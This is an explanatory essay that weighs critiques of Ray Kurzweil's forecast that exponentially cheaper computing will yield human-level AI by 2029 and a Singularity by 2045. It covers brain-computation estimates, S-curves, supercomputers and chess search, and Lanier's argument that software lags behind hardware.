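# Critiques of Ray Kurzweil's claim that growing computing power will lead to superintelligence

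## Kurzweil's argument and what he says about software

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, forecasts that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that around 2045 people will merge with machines far more capable than themselves, an event he calls the Singularity. His forecast starts from the measured fall in the price of computation. Computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers have objected to it for more than twenty years, and many of their objections rest on the claim that making a computer faster does not make it smarter.

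Kurzweil came to forecasting through business. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his latest book on the subject, traces the flatbed scanner and the first reading machine for the blind to his work in the 1970s and 1980s. He concluded that most inventions fail because of bad timing, so he charted what computers could do for a given price and designed his products for the computers he expected to exist at release. He later extended the charts by decades.

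Price-performance is the amount of computation that a fixed sum buys, usually measured in calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. Moore's law is the narrower observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. General AI, or AGI, means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, across fields. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a period of technological change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He borrows the word from mathematics and physics as a metaphor for a change that people today cannot see well past, though growth rates stay finite throughout.

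### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the argument of the 2005 book runs as follows.

1. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially: it multiplies by a constant factor in each equal stretch of time.
2. Affordable machines reach the computing capacity of the human brain. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to get there by about 2010 and machines the size of a personal computer by about 2020.
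3. Researchers supply the software. They scan the brain region by region, work out what each region does and write programs that do the same (he calls this reverse-engineering the brain), while the rest of AI research adds methods of its own. He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.
4. With hardware and software both in place, machines reach human level by 2029.
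5. The machines then go far beyond human level. They join human pattern recognition to strengths that computers already have, such as exact recall, skills that one machine can copy to another, and signals at least three million times faster than the brain's. They also redesign themselves, on hardware that keeps improving, and by about 2045 the result is the Singularity.

Kurzweil uses "human level" to mean that a machine can pass the Turing test, in which judges question a machine and people by text and try to tell which is which. He has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and the two made their rules much harder than the usual ones. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil adds that a machine able to pass would have to hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to hard mathematics would show that it wasn't human. So the machine he expects in 2029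 would already outperform the best people in most fields.

Only part of Kurzweil's argument is about hardware, where the growth of price-performance can be plotted. He also predicts that the necessary software will arrive, but that depends on scientific discovery and can't be derived from trends in chip prices.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects the hardware trend to last because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In the 2024 version, information technologies get exponentially cheaper "because each advance makes it easier to design the next stage". In 2005 he had described another feedback loop, in which cheaper computing attracts more research spending and the extra spending raises the growth rate itself. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in yearly revenue by 2005.

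He applies the law to far more than computers. *One Half an Argument*, his 2001 reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, extends it to the history of life, in which the first steps took billions of years, the main body plans of animals tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and the World Wide Web only a few. The 2005 book plots such milestones on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, and they fall close to a straight line. The choice of milestones might explain the pattern, since people remember recent events in finer detail than old ones. Kurzweil answered by combining fifteen lists from different sources, among them the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and got the same line. This addresses his own bias in choosing events but is less effective against a bias that all fifteen compilers could share.

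The milestone charts cannot be used to predict dates. When the technology writer Kevin Kelly discussed a version of the chart that extended the line, Kurzweil (2006) called the extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* and wrote that the charts show only that acceleration has happened. A straight line supports a projection when time is on a linear scale and the quantity is on a logarithmic one, as in his chart of computing per dollar, so the dates have to come from price-performance.

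His own figures allow a check on that trend. Kurzweil reports that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as it did when the 2005 book appeared; his data end in 2023. The number of doublings n satisfies

2^n = 11,200, so n = log₂(11,200) ≈ 13.5.

Thirteen and a half doublings in eighteen years works out to one every sixteen months, the same rate he states elsewhere in the book. In 2005 he had put the doubling time for information technologies at about a year. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have multiplied computing per dollar by roughly 262,000, about 23 times the gain he reports.

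Growth did accelerate a little, as the law implies. The 2024 book also gives the gain since 1959 as 1.6 trillion-fold, which works out to a doubling about every twenty months before 2005. The later doubling time of sixteen months is faster than that, but well short of twelve.

The difference matters for 2045 because small changes in a doubling time compound. Suppose that $1,000 of hardware matched one brain in 2020, as Kurzweil forecast. After twenty-five years of yearly doubling, the same money would buy about 33 million brains' worth of computation. With a doubling every sixteen months, it would buy about 440,000. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil still predicts minds extended "many millions-fold" by 2045, which cheaper hardware alone would not achieve at the newer rate. Bigger budgets or better programs could cover the gap. Kurzweil does count on better programs. In a March 2025 speech in Barcelona,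 transcribed on the LifeArchitect.ai page *Ray Kurzweil*, he multiplied hardware gains by software gains to get the total.

### Do exponentials level off?

Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth in any single technology eventually stops. Transistors, for example, cannot shrink below the size of atoms. He argues that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. As one levels off, the pressure to replace it grows and another takes over. He told Science Friday, an American radio programme, in 2024 that computing had gone from relays to discrete transistors to integrated circuits while the overall trend stayed straight on a logarithmic graph. (Vacuum tubes, which he lists in Barcelona, came between relays and transistors.) Moore's law describes the integrated-circuit period. In 2005 he expected three-dimensional molecular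 circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next.

The physicist Theodore Modis is an awkward critic for Kurzweil, because the 2005 book relies on his work: Modis had sorted the lists of milestones into 28 clusters, and Kurzweil printed the result as further evidence of acceleration. Modis himself holds that such growth follows a logistic curve, the standard mathematical form of the S-curve, and that what looks like an endless exponential is its lower half. For a quantity N with a ceiling K, the logistic curve is

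N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where r is the initial growth rate and t₀ the moment when N reaches half its ceiling. At any time N grows at the rate r(1 − N/K). While N is a tiny fraction of K, the bracket is almost 1 and the curve is an exponential for all practical purposes.

A technology that starts out doubling every sixteen months still doubles about every eighteen months when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. That slowdown would be easy to miss in scattered data, yet the technology can then grow only tenfold more, which is a little over three doublings. Eighty years of apparently steady exponential growth are therefore compatible with a ceiling that is either quite close or far away. Modis's point shows that this record doesn't prove Kurzweil's case, but it doesn't prove the opposite either.

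Kurzweil also accepts that growth has a limit, set by the physics of computation. In the 2005 book, the law holds until intelligence comes close to "saturating" nearby matter and energy. He and Modis disagree about where the top of the curve lies, and whether computing will approach it along one S-curve or a series of them, with new technologies taking over from old ones. Such successions have happened several times, which is decent evidence that another can happen, but it doesn't show which technology would come next. Kurzweil conceded as much to Kelly when he said that before extending a trend, one has to check that the technologies behind it "are available and will not saturate".

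### 2029 and 2045

*The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps both dates. Apart from the slower doubling time, the biggest change is that other forecasts have moved closer to Kurzweil's. He recalled in Barcelona that when Stanford held a conference on his forecast in 2000, about 80 per cent of the experts there agreed that human-level AI would come but thought it would take a century. A 2018 survey that he cites still put it around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting website, matched his date of 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026, so he jokes that he is now one of the slower forecasters. This shift lends his date some support, but it does not show that his reasoning was right, since the other forecasters were mostly reacting to language models and he was relying on a chart of hardware prices.

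Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity has changed more than his date for it. In his 2001 reply to Lanier, he defined it as the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates biological intelligence, and placed it in "perhaps 2040 or 2050". In his 2024 book, it is the point at which people extend their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud and become millions of times more intelligent. In an October 2024 podcast, also in the LifeArchitect.ai transcripts, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him why the Singularity would not come until 2045 if machines match people by 2029. Kurzweil answered that machines would surpass people in the 2030s, but that the Singularity requires people to merge with them. He also rejected a sudden takeoff, in which an AI improves itself to unimaginable heights in almost no time, and said that growth would be very fast but still exponential.

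So Kurzweil's prediction of superintelligence should be tested against the 2030s, not 2045. The jacket of the British edition puts superintelligent AI in the 2030s, which fits what he told Diamandis.

In recent statements, Kurzweil has kept his dates or suggested earlier ones. He told Science Friday in 2024 that the Turing test would probably fall before 2029 and that he was "sticking with" 2045. In Barcelona he repeated 2029 and called 2045 "a conservative estimate". In another conversation with Diamandis, described in TeamDay's undated *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he rejected Elon Musk's date of 2026, saying that some things would remind people of AGI by then but would not convince them. At the HumanX conference in San Francisco in 2026, he said that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, according to the Korean newspaper reporter 차 (Cha), in *커즈와일 “2032년 이후 노화 사망 사라질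 것”*. His contribution to Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026) gives no dates but repeats that machine intelligence is a human creation, "a way of us expanding who we are", and that the expansion will be exponential.

### Does he think computing power is enough?

Two different claims go under Kurzweil's name, and an argument against one can leave the other untouched.

The strong claim is that enough computing power will produce superintelligence without new ideas about how intelligence works. The weaker claim is that growing computing power makes superintelligence likely, because researchers will develop the methods soon after the hardware makes them feasible.

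The purest example of the strong claim comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, rather than from Kurzweil. In his 1993 essay on the technological singularity, Vinge suggested that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. Nobody would have designed such a mind or understood it beforehand. Vinge offered this as one of several possible routes, so his forecast did not depend on it. The roboticist Hans Moravec stood closer to the middle. He thought that programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines, and that human-level programs will appear once brain-scale computers are cheap. In his account people still write the programs, but he treats their success as following more or less automatically from the hardware.

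Kurzweil denied early and repeatedly that computing power alone is enough. In his reply to Lanier, he expected hardware able to emulate a brain to be available for $1,000 by 2020, but wrote that "The software will take longer, to around 2030." He also rejected the idea that engineers could set up a huge evolutionary program and have human-level intelligence "automatically evolve itself". He agreed with Lanier that such a process would get stuck on solutions that beat their neighbours without being good. In 2005 he wrote that "neither brain size nor computer capacity is the sole determinant of intelligence", though both were enabling factors. Kelly had described him as comparing neurons with transistors to predict when computers would overtake people, which Kurzweil called an oversimplification. He wrote that his estimate of the brain's capacity "refers only to the hardware requirement", and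 that the case for the software was a separate analysis. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* quotes a 1991 interview in which he defined intelligence as "the ability to use limited resources in an effective way", which is close to what his critics would later argue against him.

Kurzweil has given readers some reason to take him for a believer in raw computing power, though. He told the Barcelona audience that he had used the price-performance data in 1999 to predict human-level machines by 2029, and he mentioned no separate forecast for software when he explained the date. In the 2005 book he credits the defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov to the "relentless doubling of computer power". Retellings then drop his qualifications. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a *Popular Mechanics*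 column, reports the 1999 forecast as AGI arriving once technology can do a trillion operations a second. This is more or less the strong claim. The figure is also odd, because it is ten thousand times smaller than the 10^16 calculations per second that Kurzweil was using for the brain by 2006.

The 2024 book also brings Kurzweil closer to Moravec. In 2005 he expected the software to come largely from studying the brain. He now gives the main role to neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples by strengthening some connections and weakening others. Kurzweil writes that a great advantage of this approach is that it lets you "solve problems without understanding them". He recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the Perceptron, at Cornell in 1964. Rosenblatt told him that the machine failed because it had only one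 layer of units, and that more layers would fix this. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea. Kurzweil compares such ideas to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which were sound in principle but useless until lighter and stronger materials existed. By his figures, computing per dollar rose about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and in the mid-2010s the hardware "finally unlocked" what neural networks could do.

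If that history is right, the main idea existed for decades before there was hardware powerful enough to use it. This is the best argument that compute comes first, but it supports only the weaker claim, because people still had to think of stacking the layers and find workable rules for adjusting the connections. Kurzweil calls those rules "a key design decision" and the subject of a great deal of research. He credits the recent surge to new algorithms and large collections of data as well as to cheap computing.

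Kurzweil holds the weaker claim, that the software will follow soon after the hardware, and "soon" is the part with the least support. He has eighty years of data on the price of computation but nothing comparable on the delay between hardware and software. His estimates of that delay have also varied, from ten years in the reply to Lanier to around five in the 2005 book, if one counts from when a personal computer has the necessary hardware. He did argue that brain scanning was also improving exponentially, with resolution doubling every year, but a sharper picture of a brain region does not by itself explain how the region works.

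Showing that computing power does not by itself produce intelligence refutes the strong claim, but Kurzweil made the same point himself in 2001. To challenge the weaker claim, a critic has to dispute the trend in hardware, the estimate of how much hardware a mind requires, or the expectation that the methods will arrive within years of the hardware rather than generations.

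## Comparing computers with the brain by operations per second

To say when computers will match the brain, Kurzweil needs a figure for the brain in the units he uses for computers, and he gets it by counting connections. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from cell to cell at junctions called synapses. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, assumes 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and allows every connection 200 calculations a second:

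10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

Kurzweil had published the same calculation in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992), a column for *Library Journal*. In 2001 he called the result "conservatively high".

Kurzweil's counts of neurons and connections are close to what neuroscientists report, but his figure of 200 calculations per second for each connection is much less reliable. In his 2005 book he bases it on the five milliseconds a synapse takes to reset, so it is a maximum, not an average. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts the average at 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Part of the evidence is that, by one estimate, an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would already use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With Carlsmith's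 rates in place of the 200, Kurzweil's formula gives 10^13 to 10^14 calculations per second, 200 to 2,000 times less than his own estimate.

Carlsmith collects several other estimates from the 2005 book. Kurzweil scaled up a program that locates sounds as the auditory system does and got 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain. He got 10^15 from a simulation of 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. For a simulation that could reproduce a particular person's personality, he allowed 1,000 calculations for each event at a synapse and got an upper bound of 10^19. The highest of these figures is 100,000 times the lowest.

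In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) bases his estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, rather than on a count of synapses. He chose the retina because programmers had already written robot-vision software that does a similar job. The retina sends the brain about a million detections of edges and movements, about ten times a second. Software needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimates that matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions per second.

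The last step is the weak one, because brain tissue may not do the same amount of work per cubic centimetre everywhere. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. The neuron counts he gave in 1998, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10^12. He warned that his figure was probably too low for simulating real neurons. It is based on efficient programs that imitate what a thousand neurons do together, so it holds only if somebody finds such programs for the rest of the brain, as people had for edge detection.

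Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods of estimating the computing power needed to match the brain. He most trusts the method that counts synaptic events. He assumes the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that each receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second, and that each spike requires 1 to 100 FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second (FLOP/s). He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed below 10 per cent. In both cases he assumes the right software, "which may be very hard to create", as well as enough memory and fast enough connections between memory and processor.

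### What counts as an operation

Kurzweil's "calculation" is an event at a synapse, and nobody has shown that such an event is equivalent to one FLOP. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can imitate with a single addition. That addition is more precise than necessary, because a standard FLOP uses 32 bits, while one study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits. But the effect of a real spike builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and another researcher allows 40 FLOP to capture this. Some simulations also update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. This requires 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, not counting the arithmetic in each update.

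Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge across the same river, but the steel bridge itself isn't equivalent to any number of bricks. Similarly, how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks depends on how the program does them.

Kurzweil's estimate also assigns nearly all the computation to the connections between neurons and almost none to the neurons themselves, each of which has to combine thousands of inputs that arrive at different times on different branches. The simplest standard models of a neuron require 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane, requires about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or roughly 10^17 for the brain.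 In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer neural network to predict the spikes of a computer model of a single cortical neuron. Carlsmith estimates that networks of this kind require 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^18 to 10^21 for a brain. Their network was large enough to reproduce the modeled cell's behavior, but a smaller one might be too.

The machine-learning researcher Dettmers (2015) argues that neurons learn even when they do not fire, that proteins inside them process information, and that the cells keep changing which genes they use as they work. He estimates the brain's computing power at 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 50,000 times Kurzweil's estimate.

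Kurzweil accepts that synapses are more complicated than the units of an artificial neural network. In a reply reproduced in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, he says that simulations of brain regions do include this complexity, and that a region as a whole often behaves more simply than its neurons. He also argued in 2001 that most of a neuron's machinery keeps the cell alive and has nothing to do with thinking. Carlsmith makes the related argument that whatever happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends out. This is a good reason not to count every protein, but it leaves open how much of the inner machinery does change the signals. Neuroscientists do not know what most of the brain's circuits are for, so they can't yet test whether a simplified neuron does its job.

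Charts of computer power often carry labels such as "insect brain" or "mouse brain", which make computers seem to be matching one animal after another. These labels come from the same disputed conversion. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec rates animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour. Nobody had built a computer that could mimic a mouse, so the mouse's position on such a chart is an estimate, although it looks like a measurement.

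The roundworm *C. elegans* is a simple test of Kurzweil's estimate of 200 calculations per second for each neural connection. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which researchers had mapped by 1986. By his estimate, simulating the worm takes 1.4 million calculations per second, about the speed Moravec gives for a medium-sized computer of 1980. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Kurzweil's estimate may be far too low. Or computers may have been fast enough all along, but researchers didn't understand the worm well enough to simulate it. In that case, the date when hardware passes a brain is a poor guide to when anyone can imitate that brain.

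### How far a wrong estimate moves the date

Kurzweil has a general answer to disputes over the number. Estimates that are higher or lower "by orders of magnitude", he writes, shift his prediction by only a few years. If computing power doubles every T years and the brain needs k times more than he thought, the delay is

delay = T × log₂(k).

A thousandfold error in estimating the brain's operations per second shifts the date when computers match it by about ten doublings of computing capacity. That is ten years if capacity doubles every year, as Kurzweil assumed in 2005, thirteen if it doubles every sixteen months, as in his later data, and twenty if it doubles every two years.

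Larger errors are also possible. Carlsmith cites an informal poll at a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer. Most participants expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The table shows how the crossing date changes compared with an estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s.

| Operations per second for one brain | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 2 years |
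|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 7 years earlier | 9 years earlier | 13 years earlier |
| 10^19 (Kurzweil's upper bound) | 10 years later | 13 years later | 20 years later |
| 10^21 (Dettmers) | 17 years later | 22 years later | 33 years later |
| 10^25 (top of the workshop's range) | 30 years later | 40 years later | 60 years later |

So Kurzweil's reply holds for errors of the size that most estimates suggest, as long as the trend lasts for the extra years. A delay of ten or twenty years would still make a forecast for 2029 wrong, but it would matter little to someone asking only whether machines will match the brain this century.

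The reply fails if operations per second are the wrong measure, because extra doublings can't make up for a shortage of something else. Memory is a mild example. In his 1992 column, Kurzweil expected a personal machine to match the brain's speed in 2012 but its memory only in 2019. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich later lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic strengths of a simulated brain, so he had to regenerate its wiring at every time step.

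The price of memory also falls exponentially, but nobody has a comparable curve for how well we understand what program to run. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI forecasts, finds that Kurzweil's 2005 book never measures the growth of this understanding in years or compares it with the growth of hardware.

Kurzweil's 2045 date also depends on his estimate of the brain's computing power. AI Impacts reconstructs his calculation as 10^16 calculations per second per brain times ten billion people, or 10^26 for all human brains together. He expects $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 in the mid-2040s, when a year's production of computers would have a billion times the capacity of humanity. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes thirty doublings in at most fifteen years, or one every six months, whereas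 his own data show one every sixteen months. AI Impacts also sees no reason for the threshold to be a billion, since machines equal to all of humanity in the early 2030s might already be disruptive enough.

### The supercomputer test

Some supercomputers have more capacity than the brain but did not become intelligent by running, which counts against the idea that sufficient computing power produces intelligence by itself. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 FLOP/s in 2011, close to the 2010 date that Kurzweil had set for supercomputers. Its successor Fugaku reached 4 × 10^17, above the top of Carlsmith's range, and in 2022 the American machine Frontier passed 10^18. These machines simulated weather, materials and molecules because people had written programs to do so.

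This is strong evidence against the idea that a big enough computer might become intelligent on its own. A defender could answer that the brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s, as Dettmers thinks, so the test hasn't taken place yet. That answer preserves the strong claim but gives up Kurzweil's figure for the brain and the hardware dates he based on it.

Another defence is that nobody used these machines for that purpose. In 1998, when the largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, Moravec predicted that their owners would keep them for physical simulations and that AI research would have to wait for cheap computing. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the field could then speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers "and firing all the rest". That plan makes sense only if a lack of hardware limits AI research much more than a lack of ideas.

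Moravec's point does limit what the test can show. Someone could argue that a simple learning method already known in 1998 would become intelligent if it ran on enough hardware. A supercomputer running weather forecasts is no evidence against that claim, and only large learning systems can test it.

The test does not refute Kurzweil's own position, because he always expected the hardware to come before the software. His forecast for the 2010s included brain-scale supercomputers without brain-like abilities. For the same reason, the test gives the weaker claim little support. If the gap between hardware and software lasted well past 2029, that would count against him.

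### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil's forecast for personal computers is easier to check, although he gave more than one date. In the 1992 column, he predicted that a personal computer would match the brain's speed in 2012. He assumed that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would double every eighteen months, quadrupling total power. In the 2001 essay, he gave the date as about 2020 in one place and 2023 in another. The German trade magazine Computerwoche reported his forecast as $1,000 buying 10^16 calculations per second in 2020.

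Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020, but it did not. In 2020 Carlsmith listed Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip, at about 10^14 FLOP/s for roughly $10,000, or 10^13 FLOP/s for $1,000. Chips for home computers provided more computation per dollar, but not the thousand times more needed to meet the prediction.

Kurzweil's later figures confirm that computers missed his forecast of 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 by about 2020. He told Science Friday in 2024 that a dollar bought 135 billion calculations per second, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he gives half a trillion per dollar, or 5 × 10^14 for $1,000. He describes both as a 75-quadrillion-fold gain since 1939, which fits only the higher figure. Even that figure is one-twentieth of 10^16. If it holds for 2024 and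 calculations per dollar have kept doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 buys about 1.4 × 10^15 calculations per second in 2026 and will buy 10^16 around 2030, ten years late.

From the year 2000 onward, the chart in Kurzweil's 2001 essay counts the connection calculations of neural networks, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary processor operations. In ordinary operations, he was predicting no more than 2 × 10^14 per second for $1,000 in 2023. His recent figures are close to that, which makes the forecast look better. But the cheapest computing now comes from chips designed for neural networks, and their prices already reflect most of the saving he was counting on, which makes the forecast look worse.

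Moravec's forecast has held up better, mainly because his estimate for the brain was lower. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines to reach his figure of 10^14 operations per second in the 2020s. By Kurzweil's price figures, they have done so and are now at about 10^15, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. But $1,000 of hardware still reaches only a seventh of Kurzweil's own figure of 10^16.

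## Why faster hardware does not supply the program

A computer with the brain's capacity still needs a program. Kurzweil accepts this, but he and his critics disagree about where the program will come from and how much help faster hardware will be in writing it.

In 1999 the philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books and asked why more computing power should automatically produce more intelligence. As Searle reconstructed it from the book, Kurzweil's answer was that intelligence consists of finding the right formulas, combining them and applying them repeatedly until the problem is solved, and a faster machine can apply them more often. Searle granted that Kurzweil did not think brute force, meaning very large numbers of repeated simple operations, was enough. Kurzweil wrote that a machine also needs "the complete set of unifying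 formulas that underlie intelligence". He thought people would probably finish finding them in a few more decades, though he had no chart of their discovery like the one he had for machine speed.

Most of Searle's review concerns consciousness. He imagines a man who cannot play chess, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols he doesn't understand, and he uses the book to look up which symbols to pass back. With a good enough book he wins games without understanding chess, and Searle concludes that no computer understands chess just by running a program. He adds that a simulated brain would no more be conscious than a simulated stomach would digest a pizza, and that extra computing power brings a conscious machine "not one bit closer". Even if Searle is right, Kurzweil's dates could still hold, because superintelligence depends on what a system can do, whether or not it is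 conscious. Searle assumes for the sake of argument that computers will do everything Kurzweil says.

### Running the same program faster

The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He adapts the example from Vinge, who believed in the Singularity. Walsh also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Pinker compares the Singularity to the domed cities and jet-packs of his childhood, which people could easily picture but which never came. His comparison is a good reason to ask for evidence, and Kurzweil does have some in the long record of growth in computing, while nobody had anything like it for domed cities.

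The example of a dog that thinks faster but is still unlikely to play chess is a stronger argument. A computer that runs a fixed program a thousand times as fast produces the same outputs in a thousandth of the time. If none of those outputs is a sensible chess move, the extra speed does not help it play chess.

However, a program that searches through possibilities or learns from examples usually gives better answers when it has time for more steps. Researchers can also use extra capacity to run a larger program instead of a faster one, and a human brain is much larger than a dog's as well as differently organised. Walsh accepts much of this. He credits faster computers with letting researchers train on more data, and in 2016 he expected machines with superhuman intelligence within thirty or forty years. But he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace the years of experience and training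 that human intelligence depends on.

### What a thousandfold speed-up buys in chess

Researchers can calculate how much a search program benefits from extra speed. Chess is the usual example because IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, each with about 35 possible replies. A program that follows every line of play to a depth of d moves, counting each player's move separately, has to examine about

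N = 35^d positions, so d = log N / log 35.

If the machine becomes a thousand times as fast, it can examine a thousand times as many positions in the same time. The extra depth is

log 1000 / log 35 ≈ 1.94.

With about 35 options at each turn, a thousandfold speed-up lets a chess program that searches every move look about two moves further ahead, one by each player. If hardware speed doubles every sixteen months, that speed-up takes more than thirteen years. In a problem with a thousand options at each step, the same speed-up allows exactly one extra step.

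Searle, relying on press accounts, reports that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and searched twelve moves deep. A full search to that depth covers 35^12 positions, or about 3.4 × 10^18. At Deep Blue's speed, a full search would have taken more than 500 years for a single move.

Chess programs avoid most of that work with alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has already found a move that keeps the game level. It then considers a second move and finds that one of the opponent's replies captures its queen and loses nothing in return. It can reject the second move without examining the other 34 replies, because that move is already worse than the first. The program still chooses a move as good as the one a full search would have found.

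Pruning saves more the earlier the program examines the best moves. With perfect ordering, a search d moves deep examines only about 2 × 35^(d/2) positions. For twelve moves that is 3.7 billion, which Deep Blue could examine in 18 seconds. That is about 900 million times fewer than without pruning. Matching this saving with hardware alone would take about thirty doublings of speed, or forty years at one doubling every sixteen months. Real programs order moves imperfectly and save less, but the gain is still very large. Pruning also makes faster hardware more useful, because a thousandfold speed-up adds almost four moves of depth with perfect ordering, compared with about two without pruning.

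Even on fast hardware, a chess program has to judge the positions it reaches. Deep Blue's programmers gave it a formula that scored each position on factors such as captured pieces and mobility, and IBM claimed that the formula used about 8,000 factors. Searle concluded that Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers and programmers.

The arithmetic still gives Kurzweil's side some support. The work of searching grows exponentially with depth, but computing power grows exponentially with time, so depth increases steadily. A full search gets one move deeper about every seven years, and a perfectly pruned one about every three and a half. That was eventually enough to beat the world champion. But this progress is much slower than a chart of computing per dollar suggests, so it is a mistake to expect intelligence to follow that chart.

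Walsh makes the argument more general. Some problems get harder so fast as they grow that even exponential growth in computing can't keep up, and some are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case at any speed. The main reason for caution, which Walsh also gives, is that this theory mostly describes worst cases, while AI researchers rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually find a good answer. People face the same limits. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without calculating chess to the end, which Kasparov couldn't do either. Computational complexity therefore restricts what brute force can achieve, but the theory doesn't set the limit at human level.

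### Do programs improve as fast as chips?

Since a better method can be worth decades of faster hardware, it matters how quickly methods improve. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) was pessimistic about this. Before computers can design their own successors, people have to write the software that lets them start, and he saw no evidence that people could. He accused believers of expecting computers to "become smart as they become fast", with a version of Darwinian evolution producing the software that programmers did not know how to write.

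Lanier even claimed to see a reverse Moore's law, by which software gets slower and more bloated as processors get faster. Ten years earlier, a program on his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files. On a far better laptop in 2000, the job ran overnight. He gave several reasons:

- Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the time it takes to solve.
- Parts of a computer improve at different rates. His hard disk had grown faster than the connection to it, which became a bottleneck.
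- Large programs accumulate old code, and programmers spend more and more effort making new code fit it.
- Software is brittle, so a small error can stop the whole program.

Lanier did not think Moore's law was steep enough to outrun these problems without new ideas that nobody could foresee.

In his 2001 reply, Kurzweil invited Lanier to do a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs respond slowly because users keep asking them to do more. His main example was speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, required three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. In 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, required five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from software, because computing per dollar also rose nearly 800-fold over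 those sixteen years, assuming it doubled every twenty months, the average rate before 2005 by Kurzweil's later figures.

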